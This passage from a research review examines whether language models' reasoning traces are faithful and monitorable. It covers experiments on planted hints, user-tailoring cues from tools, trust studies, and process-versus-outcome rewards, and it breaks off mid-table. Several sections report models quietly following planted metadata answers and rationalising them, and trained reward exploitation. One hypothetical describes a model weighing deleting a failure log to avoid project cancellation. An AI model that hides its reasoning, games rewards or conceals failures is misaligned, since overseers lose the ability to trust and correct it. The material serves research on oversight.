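Young reports results from Chen's team that fit this reasoning. Training with outcome rewards made their model acknowledge hints somewhat more often at first, but the improvement then levelled off. When the training taught a model to exploit hints to get its reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Li and colleagues found that outcome rewards also taught image-scoring models a shortcut, which was to use a text cue unrelated to image quality.

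Dhoot and colleagues were able to separate the effects of different kinds of training, because the developers of OLMo-3 published the model at four stages. They gave each version the same 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of the MMLU knowledge test, 20 times each. The figures are percentages:

| Stage | Followed the hint | Of these, did not acknowledge it | Of the unacknowledged, still named the metadata |
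|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11 | 78 | – |
| After imitating worked traces | 19 | 43 | 48 |
| After training on preferences between answers | 15 | 57 | 57 |
| After RLVR | 10 | 51 | 76 |

The first row is weak evidence because the base model often printed an answer letter with no reasoning trace. After the imitation stage, the model often worked out the correct answer, then wrote that it would use the different answer given in the metadata. After preference training, it tended to rework the problem until it reached the hinted answer, which it presented as its own conclusion.

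RLVR made the model follow hints less often. When it did follow one, it acknowledged the hint about as often as before (the drop from 57% to 51% was not statistically significant). So in this model, outcome rewards reduced unacknowledged use of hints mainly by making the model follow fewer of them, and the habit of rationalising seems to have come from the previous training stage. Dhoot and colleagues warn against generalising from one model family.

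The final version of OLMo-3 also used its traces, which made it less likely to follow the hint. The hint raised how often the model chose the wrong option by 19 points without a trace, but by only 7 with one. When the model still followed the hint, about half of the traces left out the hint's influence.

### Cues that arrive by other routes

An assistant that searches a user's email can come across cues that nobody intended as hints. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) examines such cues in 15 open models. In one scenario, a county board has to vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model also sees evidence of the user's political views. The evidence is either a plain summary or raw material, such as Slack messages, from which the model has to infer those views. Identically worded evidence appears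 either in the user's message or in a tool's output.

A trace counted as faithful only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user, which is a higher standard than most hint experiments set. By this measure, all 15 models were faithful less often when a cue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the user's views. The gap between message and tool cues ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. OLMo seldom followed cues from tools, so its large gap was less harmful than it might seem.

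Some answers may have matched the user's views by coincidence. Gema and colleagues reduced this risk by counting only cases in which the model took no firm position when given no cue.

Instructing the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed the gap for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the models became less open about cues in the user's message. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

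### The same answer to opposite questions

Traces can also be unfaithful when the prompt contains no cue. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked 15 models pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", whose correct answers are always opposite.

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 attempts when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The reason given in the printed trace is that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina is in the Southern. That implies the salt flat is south of the river, but the model also answered no to the reversed question in 126 of 200 attempts. The reason in the printed trace for that question is that "south of" means little for places on different continents. A reader who saw only one of these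 traces might find it convincing.

Arcuschin and colleagues had each model answer both questions in each of 4,834 pairs ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 points and the errors followed the model's general lean towards yes or no on questions of that kind. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, at 13.5%. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it wrote a trace of up to 1,024 tokens, had 0.04%, or two pairs. The strict threshold leaves out weaker leanings, but these rates suggest that the problem was already rare on simple factual comparisons in the best models of early 2025.

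A longer trace did not always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slightly less consistent with a limit of 64,000 tokens than with a lower limit. On some questions that it had declined to answer at the lower limit for lack of information, it made up reasons for a yes or a no at the higher one.

The cause of this pattern is less certain. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the wording biases a model towards yes or no before it starts to write, and that the trace then justifies that answer. Using probes, they could detect part of this bias before the trace began. But the wording may instead change which facts the model recalls. If it recalls one release date for a film when answering one question and a different date when answering the other, each trace could accurately report how the model reached its answer, even though the traces contradict each other.

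### What an incomplete trace is good for

Someone who reads traces to catch misbehaviour needs enough clues to tell what the model is doing, but not a full account of its computation. Researchers call traces' capacity to provide these clues monitorability. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, made the case for relying on it in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Their subtitle calls it a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety.

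An unfaithful trace can still give readers good reason to check where the answer came from. After RLVR, 76% of the OLMo-3 traces that failed to acknowledge the hint still named the metadata that contained it. In one, the model based its choice on a "success rate" listed beside the planted answer, but never wrote that it had copied the answer from the metadata.

Young's results also give a reason to read the traces and not only the final answers shown to users. A keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. The count is crude because a model can mention a hint only to reject it, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

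In Gema and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the traces helped monitors very little. They asked GPT-5.6-Luna to detect answers that the model had tailored to the user's views. Given the context, the trace and the answer, it ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time (chance is 50%). Leaving out the trace lowered that rate by one or two points for cues in the user's message and made no detectable difference for cues from a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o mini, gained two to three points from the traces in every condition.

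The two results are compatible. A slanted opinion is visible in the answer itself, so the trace adds little, but the letter B looks the same whether a model worked it out or copied it. Gema and colleagues also found that their monitors did worse in conditions where the traces left out more of the tailoring. So faithful traces still help a monitor, even if it can work without complete faithfulness.

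The two properties still need separate tests. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares whether a trace acknowledged an appeal to authority with how strongly that appeal affected the model internally. The correlation was almost exactly zero, but the comparison covered only 30 traces, too few to show that the two are unrelated.

### Calculations too long to do silently

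Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that a model has to write some of its reasoning in the trace when a task needs more computation than the model does for a single token. On easier tasks, the trace may justify a choice the model has already made, and it need not include the real reason. The tasks that people most want to catch a model doing, such as planning a complicated attack, may well be too hard for the model to do without writing out some of its reasoning.

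Emmons and colleagues tested this on Gemini models by replacing the simple hint with one that the model had to calculate. Dhoot and colleagues repeated the test on their eleven models. In one version, the letters are numbered from A = 0, and the hinted option is the one whose number is the remainder when X + D is divided by 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26 and the remainder is 2, which is option C.

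With calculated hints, the rate at which models followed a hint without acknowledging it fell close to the no-hint rate for most models. For GPT-5.5, it fell from 38 points above the no-hint rate to 5 points above. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the hints but nearly always wrote out the calculation. The main exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 points above the no-hint rate, though it had a different kind of calculated hint. GPT-OSS-120B, Nemotron 3 and OLMo-3 changed little because they had seldom followed the simple hints without acknowledging them.

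These results are consistent with the argument but don't show that its proposed mechanism caused them. As Dhoot and colleagues point out, a model may ignore a hint that requires calculation because it can't do the calculation without writing it out, or because having to write out the steps makes it less likely to use a planted answer. If the second explanation is right, monitoring would depend on the model's tendencies rather than on a limit to its abilities.

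They therefore also measured the limit directly, by having the models work out the hinted option with a trace and then without one. Nearly all the models could decode nearly every hint with a trace, but without one the results depended on the model and the type of puzzle. When the hint was the remainder of a product of two large numbers, most models needed the trace. GPT-5.5 was 44 to 56 points more accurate with it, but Claude Opus 4.8 gained at most 12.

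Part of the reason may be that this calculation is shorter than it looks. The remainder of 42,098 × 4,657 on division by 4 depends only on the last two digits of each number. These leave remainders of 2 and 1, so the product leaves 2. A model that has learned this trick can skip the long multiplication. How hard a task is for a person or an older model is therefore a poor guide to what a new model has to write down, and Dhoot and colleagues conclude that developers must test each model separately.

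The models also wrote out more than they had to. Even on puzzles that a model could solve without a trace, it followed the hint silently no more than 30% of the time. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made writing things out a habit. They find this encouraging, but because the models don't need to write out their steps on these puzzles, the habit could disappear if developers trained them against a monitor that reads the traces.

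Kambhampati and colleagues would not be satisfied with the necessity argument alone. They say that reading traces as thoughts "has little concrete supporting evidence", and the argument shows that intermediate results pass through the text but not that a person can read them there. In Puduppully and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, even traces with scrambled openings helped small models. Dhoot and colleagues, however, provide some of the concrete evidence that the sceptics ask for. When current models followed a hint that required calculation, their judge usually found the actual steps of the calculation in the trace, in ordinary notation. This evidence covers one narrow kind of task, in which nobody had told the models to hide anything.

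Newer models may not follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and calls for ways of auditing models beyond reading their traces. Gizmodo noted that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had co-authored Korbak and colleagues' paper the year before.

The limit on how much a model can compute without writing it down may also rise. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra is a looped Transformer, a design that can run the same layers several times before the model writes a token. More passes let the model take more successive steps without writing, so fewer tasks would require a written trace. The safety researchers Fortune consulted were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the design further, until nobody could follow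 a model's reasoning. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping traces monitorable.

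## How purposeful-looking reasoning misleads its readers

Most readers of a trace have only the text to go by, and it often resembles a careful person's work. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) prints a trace in which DeepSeek-R1 solves an integral from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Partway through, the model writes "But wait" and rederives a rule it has just used, which is a real check. After reaching the right answer, option A, it writes that it should be careful and confirms that x² cos x is an even function, which it had already established. It then writes "But wait" again and concludes that the answer field should contain the letter A.

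The same two words introduce a useful check in one place and a point of formatting in another, so readers can't take them as a sign of care. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from traces on MATH problems, where the position and context of reflective steps mattered more than their presence.

Readers may be inclined to trust signs of deliberation. In *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* (De Neys and Raoelison, 2025), people read short descriptions of someone who reasoned either quickly and intuitively or slowly and deliberately. They rated the slow thinkers as smarter and more trustworthy, and the difference remained after controlling for how often each had been right. Because the descriptions were of people, the study gives reason to suspect the same bias towards models but doesn't show it. Two versions of ChatGPT also rated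 the slow thinkers higher, so researchers who use language models to judge reasoning traces may get biased judgments.

### An experiment on trust

Palod and colleagues tested whether traces lead people to accept wrong answers. Their 125 participants were high-school graduates who knew some mathematics, physics and chemistry but would struggle to solve the exam's problems themselves. Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. They earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgment.

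The participants were in five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the full trace, a summary of it by GPT-4o mini, an argument for the answer by DeepSeek-V3, or arguments by DeepSeek-V3 both for and against it. The table gives the percentage of answers that each group accepted:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 |
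| Full trace | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 |

In the table, full traces raised people's acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left their acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. Summaries slightly lowered acceptance of wrong answers, and only the one-sided argument raised it, by about 4 points. These results don't support the claim in Palod and colleagues' abstract that traces are "persuasive but not informative" and make people accept answers whether or not they are right. Kambhampati and colleagues repeat that claim in their position paper.

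Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was 47.3% for people who saw only the answers and 41.9% for those who saw traces. They attribute the higher figure to participants who knew too little to judge an answer on its own, and so seem to concede that the traces helped. People who said they could not solve a problem judged the answer correctly 58.9% of the time with a trace and 46.7% without one.

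The experiment was too small to rule out the harm its authors describe. Each percentage in the table comes from about 100 judgments, and they report no significance tests. Even if every judgment were independent, the margin of error on the comparison of wrong answers would be about 14 percentage points either way.

There is better evidence of persuasion in a question that participants answered after each judgment, about whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The published percentages are enough to work out how many answers people accepted in each case:

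| Participant's view | Judgments | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trace helped | 113 | 89 | 84 |
| The trace did not help | 87 | 53 | 22 |
| The summary helped | 128 | 83 | 71 |
| The summary did not help | 72 | 32 | 18 |

People who felt a trace had helped them accepted almost every answer and could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Those who felt it had not helped were much better at telling them apart.

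A convincing trace may not have caused participants to accept the answer. They judged the answer before rating the trace, so those who already believed the answer may have rated the trace more generously. Consistent with this explanation, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that when readers saw flawed reasoning, their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, and the more they agreed, the fewer errors they noticed.

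The ratings also show how easily people can feel they understand a model. Participants found the one-sided argument helpful in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the actual trace. But DeepSeek-V3 wrote that argument from only the question and the answer, with no information about how DeepSeek-R1 had reached it. Its instructions were to explain why the answer was correct, even though the answer was wrong half the time.

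None of the groups saw a trace without its "wait" and "let me check", so the experiment can't show what such phrases contribute. *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of a tool that turns traces into diagrams, found that repeated self-checks and hesitations made some participants more doubtful. Most of the others said they became more trusting, which they linked to understanding the reasoning better. However, the answers were easy to verify, and nearly everyone judged them correctly.

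### Useful to a model, tiring for a person

A trace can be useful to a model and still be hard for a person to follow. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models to imitate different kinds of traces for questions about which events in a person's life overlapped. Three of the four models were most accurate after imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces. Short traces that a program built from the correct facts did worse, as did summaries and explanations that GPT-4o mini wrote from DeepSeek-R1's traces.

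The researchers then asked 100 people to rate the traces, with 25 people for each kind. These are some of their ratings on a five-point scale:

| Statement or question | DeepSeek-R1 | Summary | Explanation | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| The reasoning fits the given facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
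| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should optimise traces for the model's performance and write separate explanations for people. That is reasonable advice, but the experiment doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1's traces lacked meaning. Readers gave high ratings to summaries of the same traces, so the traces' length and wandering probably bothered them. The models in this experiment also learned by imitation, so the result doesn't directly show what reinforcement learning does to traces.

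Most worryingly, people rated the summaries as having fewer gaps than the original traces, even though GPT-4o mini had to condense each trace to fewer than 100 words and so must have left out most of the steps. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users summaries rather than raw traces, and a summary can hide the hesitations and dead ends that might have made a reader suspicious. In the trust experiment, however, summaries led people to accept fewer wrong answers than full traces did, though the difference was only 3 points.

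### Length as a sign of effort

A long trace suggests that the model worked hard, and on some tasks models do write longer traces for problems that take people more effort. Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT reported this in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (*PNAS*, November 2025). They gave people and models the same problems, of seven types, and compared people's response times with the number of tokens in the models' traces. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took the least effort for both, and puzzles about working out how one coloured grid changes into another took the most.

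*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the length of DeepSeek-R1's traces had a correlation of 0.97 with human response time across seven types of problem, though this rests on only seven averages. Within a type, the correlation averaged 0.57, so response times account for about a third of the variation in length. The length of a single trace is therefore only a rough guide to how hard a person would find the problem.

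De Varda told MIT News that the traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the real computation probably doesn't take place in language. The length of a trace can still correlate with the difficulty of the problem, since that correlation depends on the number of words and not on what they mean.

Three replies in *PNAS* disputed what the correlation between trace length and human effort shows. Vankov and colleagues changed the reasoning-effort setting in GPT-OSS-120B and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote at length about 2 + 2. They concluded that it may have learned a wordy style rather than a way of matching effort to difficulty. Hu argued that traces may help produce the text that follows without being a record of the underlying computation. Dujmović argued that similar behaviour doesn't imply a similar mechanism,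 and compared the finding to a likeness between a bird and a car. De Varda and colleagues answered that they were describing how effort varies across problems, not claiming that people and models use the same steps, and that a trace needn't be faithful for its length to track human effort.

Hu later tested this with Wang on two GPT-OSS models. In all six tasks, trace length correlated with human response times at every effort setting. Hu and Wang take this as a sign that models learn during training how much to write for each problem. But the effort setting barely changed trace length on arithmetic and changed it only modestly on the other tasks, so the correlations were unlikely to change. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive.

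Their arithmetic results are a better reply to Vankov and colleagues. Harder versions of a problem, such as sums with a carry rather than without, had longer traces than easier versions in 47 of 48 comparisons. These are really 16 comparisons, each made at three similar settings, and some of the difference must come from copying out longer problems. The effect of a carry is harder to explain that way. A carry slowed people down significantly when the problem was in digits but not when it was in words, and the larger model's traces had the same pattern.

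On unfamiliar problems, the length of a model's trace can stop reflecting how much search the problem requires. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested one of the small models that had learned to find routes by imitating A* searches of corridor mazes. On new mazes of the same kind, its traces were roughly as long as the search required. They then gave it 100 grids with no walls, where finding a route takes almost no search. It found a valid route in only five, and on some of the easiest grids it kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens.

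They infer that length reflects how far a problem is from the training data, rather than how much computation it needs. This may partly depend on what counts as difficulty, since a person can also spend a long time on a simple puzzle of an unfamiliar kind, and a grid without walls was evidently hard for this model. But a reader who took 32,000 tokens as a sign of progress would be badly mistaken. The model was not trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that length can mislead, but not how much it does so in current systems.

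Reasoning length and accuracy are also oddly related in large models trained with outcome rewards. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a test in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 300 more tokens to square a number than to do a task that combined adding and squaring, although it was less accurate on the combined task. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that on several competition problems, the same model's accuracy rose as its traces got longer, up to a point, and then fell. When it multiplied numbers of more than 12 digits, it almost always failed however much it wrote.

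Traces can also grow longer for reasons unrelated to the problem. Boppana and colleagues found that a model may keep writing after its answer has settled, and versions of GRPO that divide by length favour long wrong answers over short ones. A model trained to imitate long traces can learn to write at length without learning when a problem calls for it. Hu and Wang cite an experiment in which the average correlation between trace length and human response times was 0.64 for models trained by reinforcement learning and 0.34 for models trained to imitate their traces.

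### Reading intent into a trace

Readers also look for motives in a trace, and a reassuring trace can mislead them by leaving out the basis for an answer, as when GPT-5.5 took an option from the metadata and presented it as the result of its own work. Models may also fail to acknowledge that a trace influenced their answer, as *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes.

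An alarming trace can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose a model that manages a company's software tests writes, "They will cancel the project if they see this failure, so I could delete the log," and then reports the failure honestly. A reader who saw only that sentence might conclude that the model had planned a cover-up. But the model may have been continuing a familiar kind of story from its training text, or it may have considered an option and dropped it, which the same reader would call exploration in a mathematics problem.

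Kambhampati and colleagues object that some researchers interpret a mismatch between trace and answer as a sign that the model is learning to cheat. If traces have no dependable meaning, a mismatch doesn't show that the model meant to deceive anyone. The objection is fair when the mismatch is the only evidence, but weaker when the model's actions are also suspicious, for example when it writes code that recognises the tests and prints the expected results.

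A passage can also be dangerous without expressing a real wish. When Bogdan and colleagues replaced single sentences in traces, plans influenced the final answer more than calculations did. A sentence about deleting the log might make the deletion more likely in the same way. It would therefore be careless to dismiss the sentence as imitation, and equally careless to treat it as a confession.

A researcher can investigate such a passage without settling whether the model has intentions. They can continue the trace with and without the sentence, as Bogdan and colleagues did, and count how often the model deletes the log. They can also change the scenario so that a failed test no longer threatens the project. If the model still deletes the log just as often, the motive stated in the trace probably doesn't explain the deletion. A command to delete the log is much stronger evidence than a sentence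 about deleting it, even on Kambhampati and colleagues' view.

### Checking the answer or reading the trace

Kambhampati and colleagues want the user, a third party or a program to check the answer, whatever the trace looks like. They think it is dangerous to make traces look more human, because people ask these models for solutions they don't know and may be unable to verify. They also advise against relying on traces for safety monitoring in critical settings without better evidence that the text corresponds to the model's internal computation. Weiyan Shi, who co-authored a study in which models did nearly as well after losing half of their reasoning, gave a milder warning in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), saying that readers should be careful because the traces "may not be linked to the final output".

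Checking the answer is clearly better where it is easy, as with a route through a maze or a program with thorough tests. It is little help to people like the participants in the trust experiment, who by design had no way to check. Many useful tasks have no automatic checker, which is why DeepSeek left proofs out of its training. And checking the answer can't reveal that the model took it from a stolen answer key, because the answer would still be right.

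Korbak and colleagues defend monitoring, and their case requires only that a reasoning trace be partial evidence of whether a model is misbehaving. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of its tasks, and that an alarming passage appears in 60% of the traces from those tasks and in 5% of the rest. After such a passage, the chance that the model is misbehaving rises from 1% to about 11%. Without one, it falls to 0.4%, so a clean trace would still leave some risk. About nine in ten alarms would be false, but an alarm would still be a good reason to investigate.

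These figures are invented, and the sceptics can reply that nobody knows the real ones for a new model. The rates may also change as training continues, so developers would have to keep measuring them against what the model does. Using traces this way still seems better than ignoring them, as long as nobody treats a clean trace as proof of good behaviour.

For ordinary answers, a trace can also make checking easier. DeepSeek-R1's trace for the integral gives x² cos x as the derivative of (x² − 2) sin x + 2x cos x. Anyone who knows some calculus can confirm this in one line, without relying on the trace's tone or how often it includes the word "wait", though other readers would still need someone to check it for them.

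## Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

If an outcome reward lets wrong steps through, the obvious remedy is to grade the steps as well. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), before the current reasoning models existed. They trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. For each version, they counted wrong answers and had people read 200 solutions with correct answers to see how many contained a wrong step.

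One version learned from answers alone. It wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those with the right answer, and repeated the process. Another imitated solutions written by people, which supervises every step. At test time, each version again wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model (a second model that scores solutions) selected one. The figures are percentages:

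| What the model learned from | How its solution was selected | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Right answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1 | 3.5 |
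| Scores from a reward model trained on answers | The same kind of reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 |

The first two rows show how checking only final answers can miss bad reasoning. On 1,000 problems, the two versions would get nearly the same number right, 765 and 777. But about 151 of the 765 would have a wrong step, compared with 89 of the 777.

One of these solutions answers a problem about how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly finds that he uses 6 a day, but then writes that "there are 2 days in a day" before multiplying by 2 to get 12. A program that checks only the answer would find no error, even if it also checked the arithmetic.

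The readers often disagreed about what counted as a wrong step. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both readers had to object and 31.7% if one objection were enough. The same range for the second row is 4.8% to 18.0%. The differences between individual rows are therefore approximate, though the overall pattern is fairly consistent.

The last row is the most surprising, because nobody graded any steps for it. The reward model was trained only to predict which solutions would end in the right answer. Yet its predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time, and the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it learned to check steps because that is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They conclude that low trace error requires either feedback on steps or a reward model that imitates such feedback.

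They also warn that outcome rewards may look better in mathematics than they would elsewhere, since a wrong step in a calculation usually makes the answer wrong. In other tasks, bad behaviour can increase the reward. An assistant rewarded for user satisfaction, for example, might get higher ratings by manipulating its users.

### Step rewards for a small model

A more recent comparison used GRPO. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with different mixtures of two rewards. The outcome reward was 1 for the right answer. The process reward was the share of steps in an attempt that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for attempts that had more than one and a half times as many steps as the reference. They measured accuracy on 1,319 questions and examined the traces for 45 of them. The results are percentages:

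| Reward | Right answers | Valid traces | Steps that match the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8 | 40 | 77 |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3 | – | – |
| Half and half | 57.4 | – | – |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1 | 60 | 84 |
| Steps only | 63.7 | 22 | 64 |

The model rewarded only for its steps produced the most right answers and the fewest valid traces. This contradicts the paper's abstract, according to which the step-only model produced more valid steps than the answer-only model. The abstract also describes the step-only model's traces as closer in length to the reference, but they were off by an average of 6.5 steps, compared with 3.6 for the answer-only model. GPT-4o, used as a judge, often found contradictions in these longer traces.

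The difference in validity is 10 traces versus 18, out of 45, with one training run each, so it may be chance. The accuracy result also doesn't cleanly separate rewarding steps from rewarding answers, because the last calculation in a GSM8K reference solution normally gives the final answer, so the steps-only reward still rewards right answers. It also gives the model information about which intermediate numbers are correct, but no credit for a valid solution by another route. The study is modest evidence that more detailed rewards help a small model find answers, and it gives little reason to expect sounder traces from step rewards alone.

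Liu and colleagues, who found that most failed attempts begin with correct steps, think that training methods use step graders badly. A typical method adds up the grader's scores for each step and trains the model to maximise the total. But these scores are noisy and biased, and a step's exact score is hard to define. Their method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), uses the grader only to find the first error, which has a definite location. In a failed attempt, the steps before that error get a share α of the credit for a success, and the steps from the error onward get none.

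In the batch of eight attempts at 15% of 240, GRPO favoured the false step "10% is 26" over the correct "10% is 24". VPPO gives partial credit to "10% is 24" in the four failed attempts that began with it. If the model's probabilities match the shares in the batch, an α of 0.5 halves the push towards 26, and an α of 1 removes it. VPPO never favours 24 over 26, because it doesn't check right-answer attempts for errors, so the attempt that reached the right answer despite using 26 keeps its full reward.

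The method helps most on hard problems, where every attempt in a group may fail and GRPO then learns nothing. Liu and colleagues prove this for an idealised tree of H steps with very few correct paths. The number of attempts needed for training grows at least as fast as 2^H/H with an outcome reward, but roughly in proportion to H with their reward. For 20 steps, leaving aside constants and logarithms, that is about 52,000 attempts compared with 20. They also report higher pass@1 and pass@k than GRPO on several mathematics tests. VPPO therefore makes use of good work in failed attempts, which outcome rewards waste, but it still rewards wrong steps in attempts that reach the right answer.

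### A few worked traces before reinforcement learning

An outcome reward can't reinforce useful steps that a model never writes, so Yu and colleagues tried showing the model such steps before reinforcement learning. They picked eight puzzles, such as rotating a matrix or counting the ones in a binary number, on which traces had become nearly useless after ordinary RLVR. A stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, wrote solutions as if teaching a student. Qwen2.5-3B learned to imitate the reasoning in these solutions, but not the final answers, and then went through ordinary reinforcement learning with an outcome reward.

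These are approximate averages at the end of training. Causal importance measures how much the answer depends on the trace, and sufficiency measures whether a second model can get the answer from the trace alone:

| Worked traces | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 30% without worked traces and reached 50% to 63% with the larger sets of traces. After 64 examples, the model's trace for a matrix puzzle listed the matrix after each operation, whereas before it had only restated the task.

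Both scores continued to rise during reinforcement learning, even though the reward still did not depend on the trace. This is probably because a good step earns credit only when the model uses its trace to reach the answer, rather than computing the answer directly from the question. A few dozen examples may be enough to get a model to start using its trace.

Part of the increase in causal importance may come from trace length, however. The score is higher when the answer becomes clear late in the trace, and for the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, its correlation with length was 0.7. The gain in accuracy is harder to attribute to length, but some of it must come from o3-mini, from which the model learned methods as well as a habit of using its own traces.

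This method needs few examples, but it requires a teacher that can already do the task and explain it. For a frontier model, that means finding people who can write such solutions. The examples also determine the style of the traces. DeepSeek's annotators had already used examples to give DeepSeek-R1 its chatty first-person style, so a developer can use the same technique to make traces more useful or merely more appealing.

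### Paying the model to use its trace

Yu and colleagues also tried to improve the traces without a teacher, by adding one of their two measures to the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \alpha \cdot \text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad R = R_{\text{answer}} + \beta \cdot \text{CIR}$$

SR is sufficiency and CIR is causal importance. They got the best results with α and β set to 1, so a fully sufficient trace adds as much reward as a right answer. To save computing time, they measured causal importance at only ten points in each trace.

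Each reward raised its own measure and generally the other one too, while accuracy stayed about the same as with an outcome reward alone. Accuracy was also about the same in three further runs with the causal-importance reward, though the models learned more slowly at first. The extra reward didn't reliably help the model find answers to puzzles that the starting model almost never solved, since it contains no information about how to solve them.

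A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its trace, because the second model would then give the same answer with or without being shown the question separately. Yu and colleagues therefore rescored the traces after deleting every paraphrase of the question, and sufficiency still rose. GPT-4o mini also found concrete steps and explicit calculations in more of the traces than after the worked examples, though the language was less varied.

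Neither measure requires the steps to be true. The second model is told to follow the trace exactly, without adding its own knowledge. For 5 + 4, it could follow "Two fives are 10, four is two less than five, take away one" to the answer 9 and count the trace as sufficient, even though the second step is false. So a trace can earn the full reward for sufficiency and still mislead a student learning from it.

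The causal-importance reward has a different weakness. It is higher when a model reaches the answer late, so a model could get most of the reward by putting filler before the step that matters. Yu and colleagues' quality checks suggest that their model did not mainly learn to do this, but longer training would give it more opportunity to learn it.

The sufficiency reward is also expensive because it needs two calls to an outside model for every attempt. Yu and colleagues therefore sampled four attempts per question instead of eight and could not afford to repeat the runs that used this reward.

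### Filtering out performative attempts

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, tried to train away the text that a model writes after its answer has settled. To label it, they cut each trace after every step and made the model answer. Once a partial trace gave the right answer, they counted every later step as performative. They trained a probe to detect those steps from the starting model's internal activity, then froze the model and the probe.

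During GRPO, they run the text of each new attempt through the frozen model and average the probe's scores across it. An attempt whose average is above a threshold gets no reward and an advantage of zero. Suppose four of eight attempts are right and the probe flags two of those four. The mean reward falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so each unflagged success gets an advantage of +1.73 instead of +1, and each failure gets −0.58 instead of −1. Training makes the more economical successes more likely, which makes performative traces less likely without punishing them directly.

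The clearest result came from an 8-billion-parameter model on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench:

| Training | Performative traces (%) | Right answers (%) | Average trace length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
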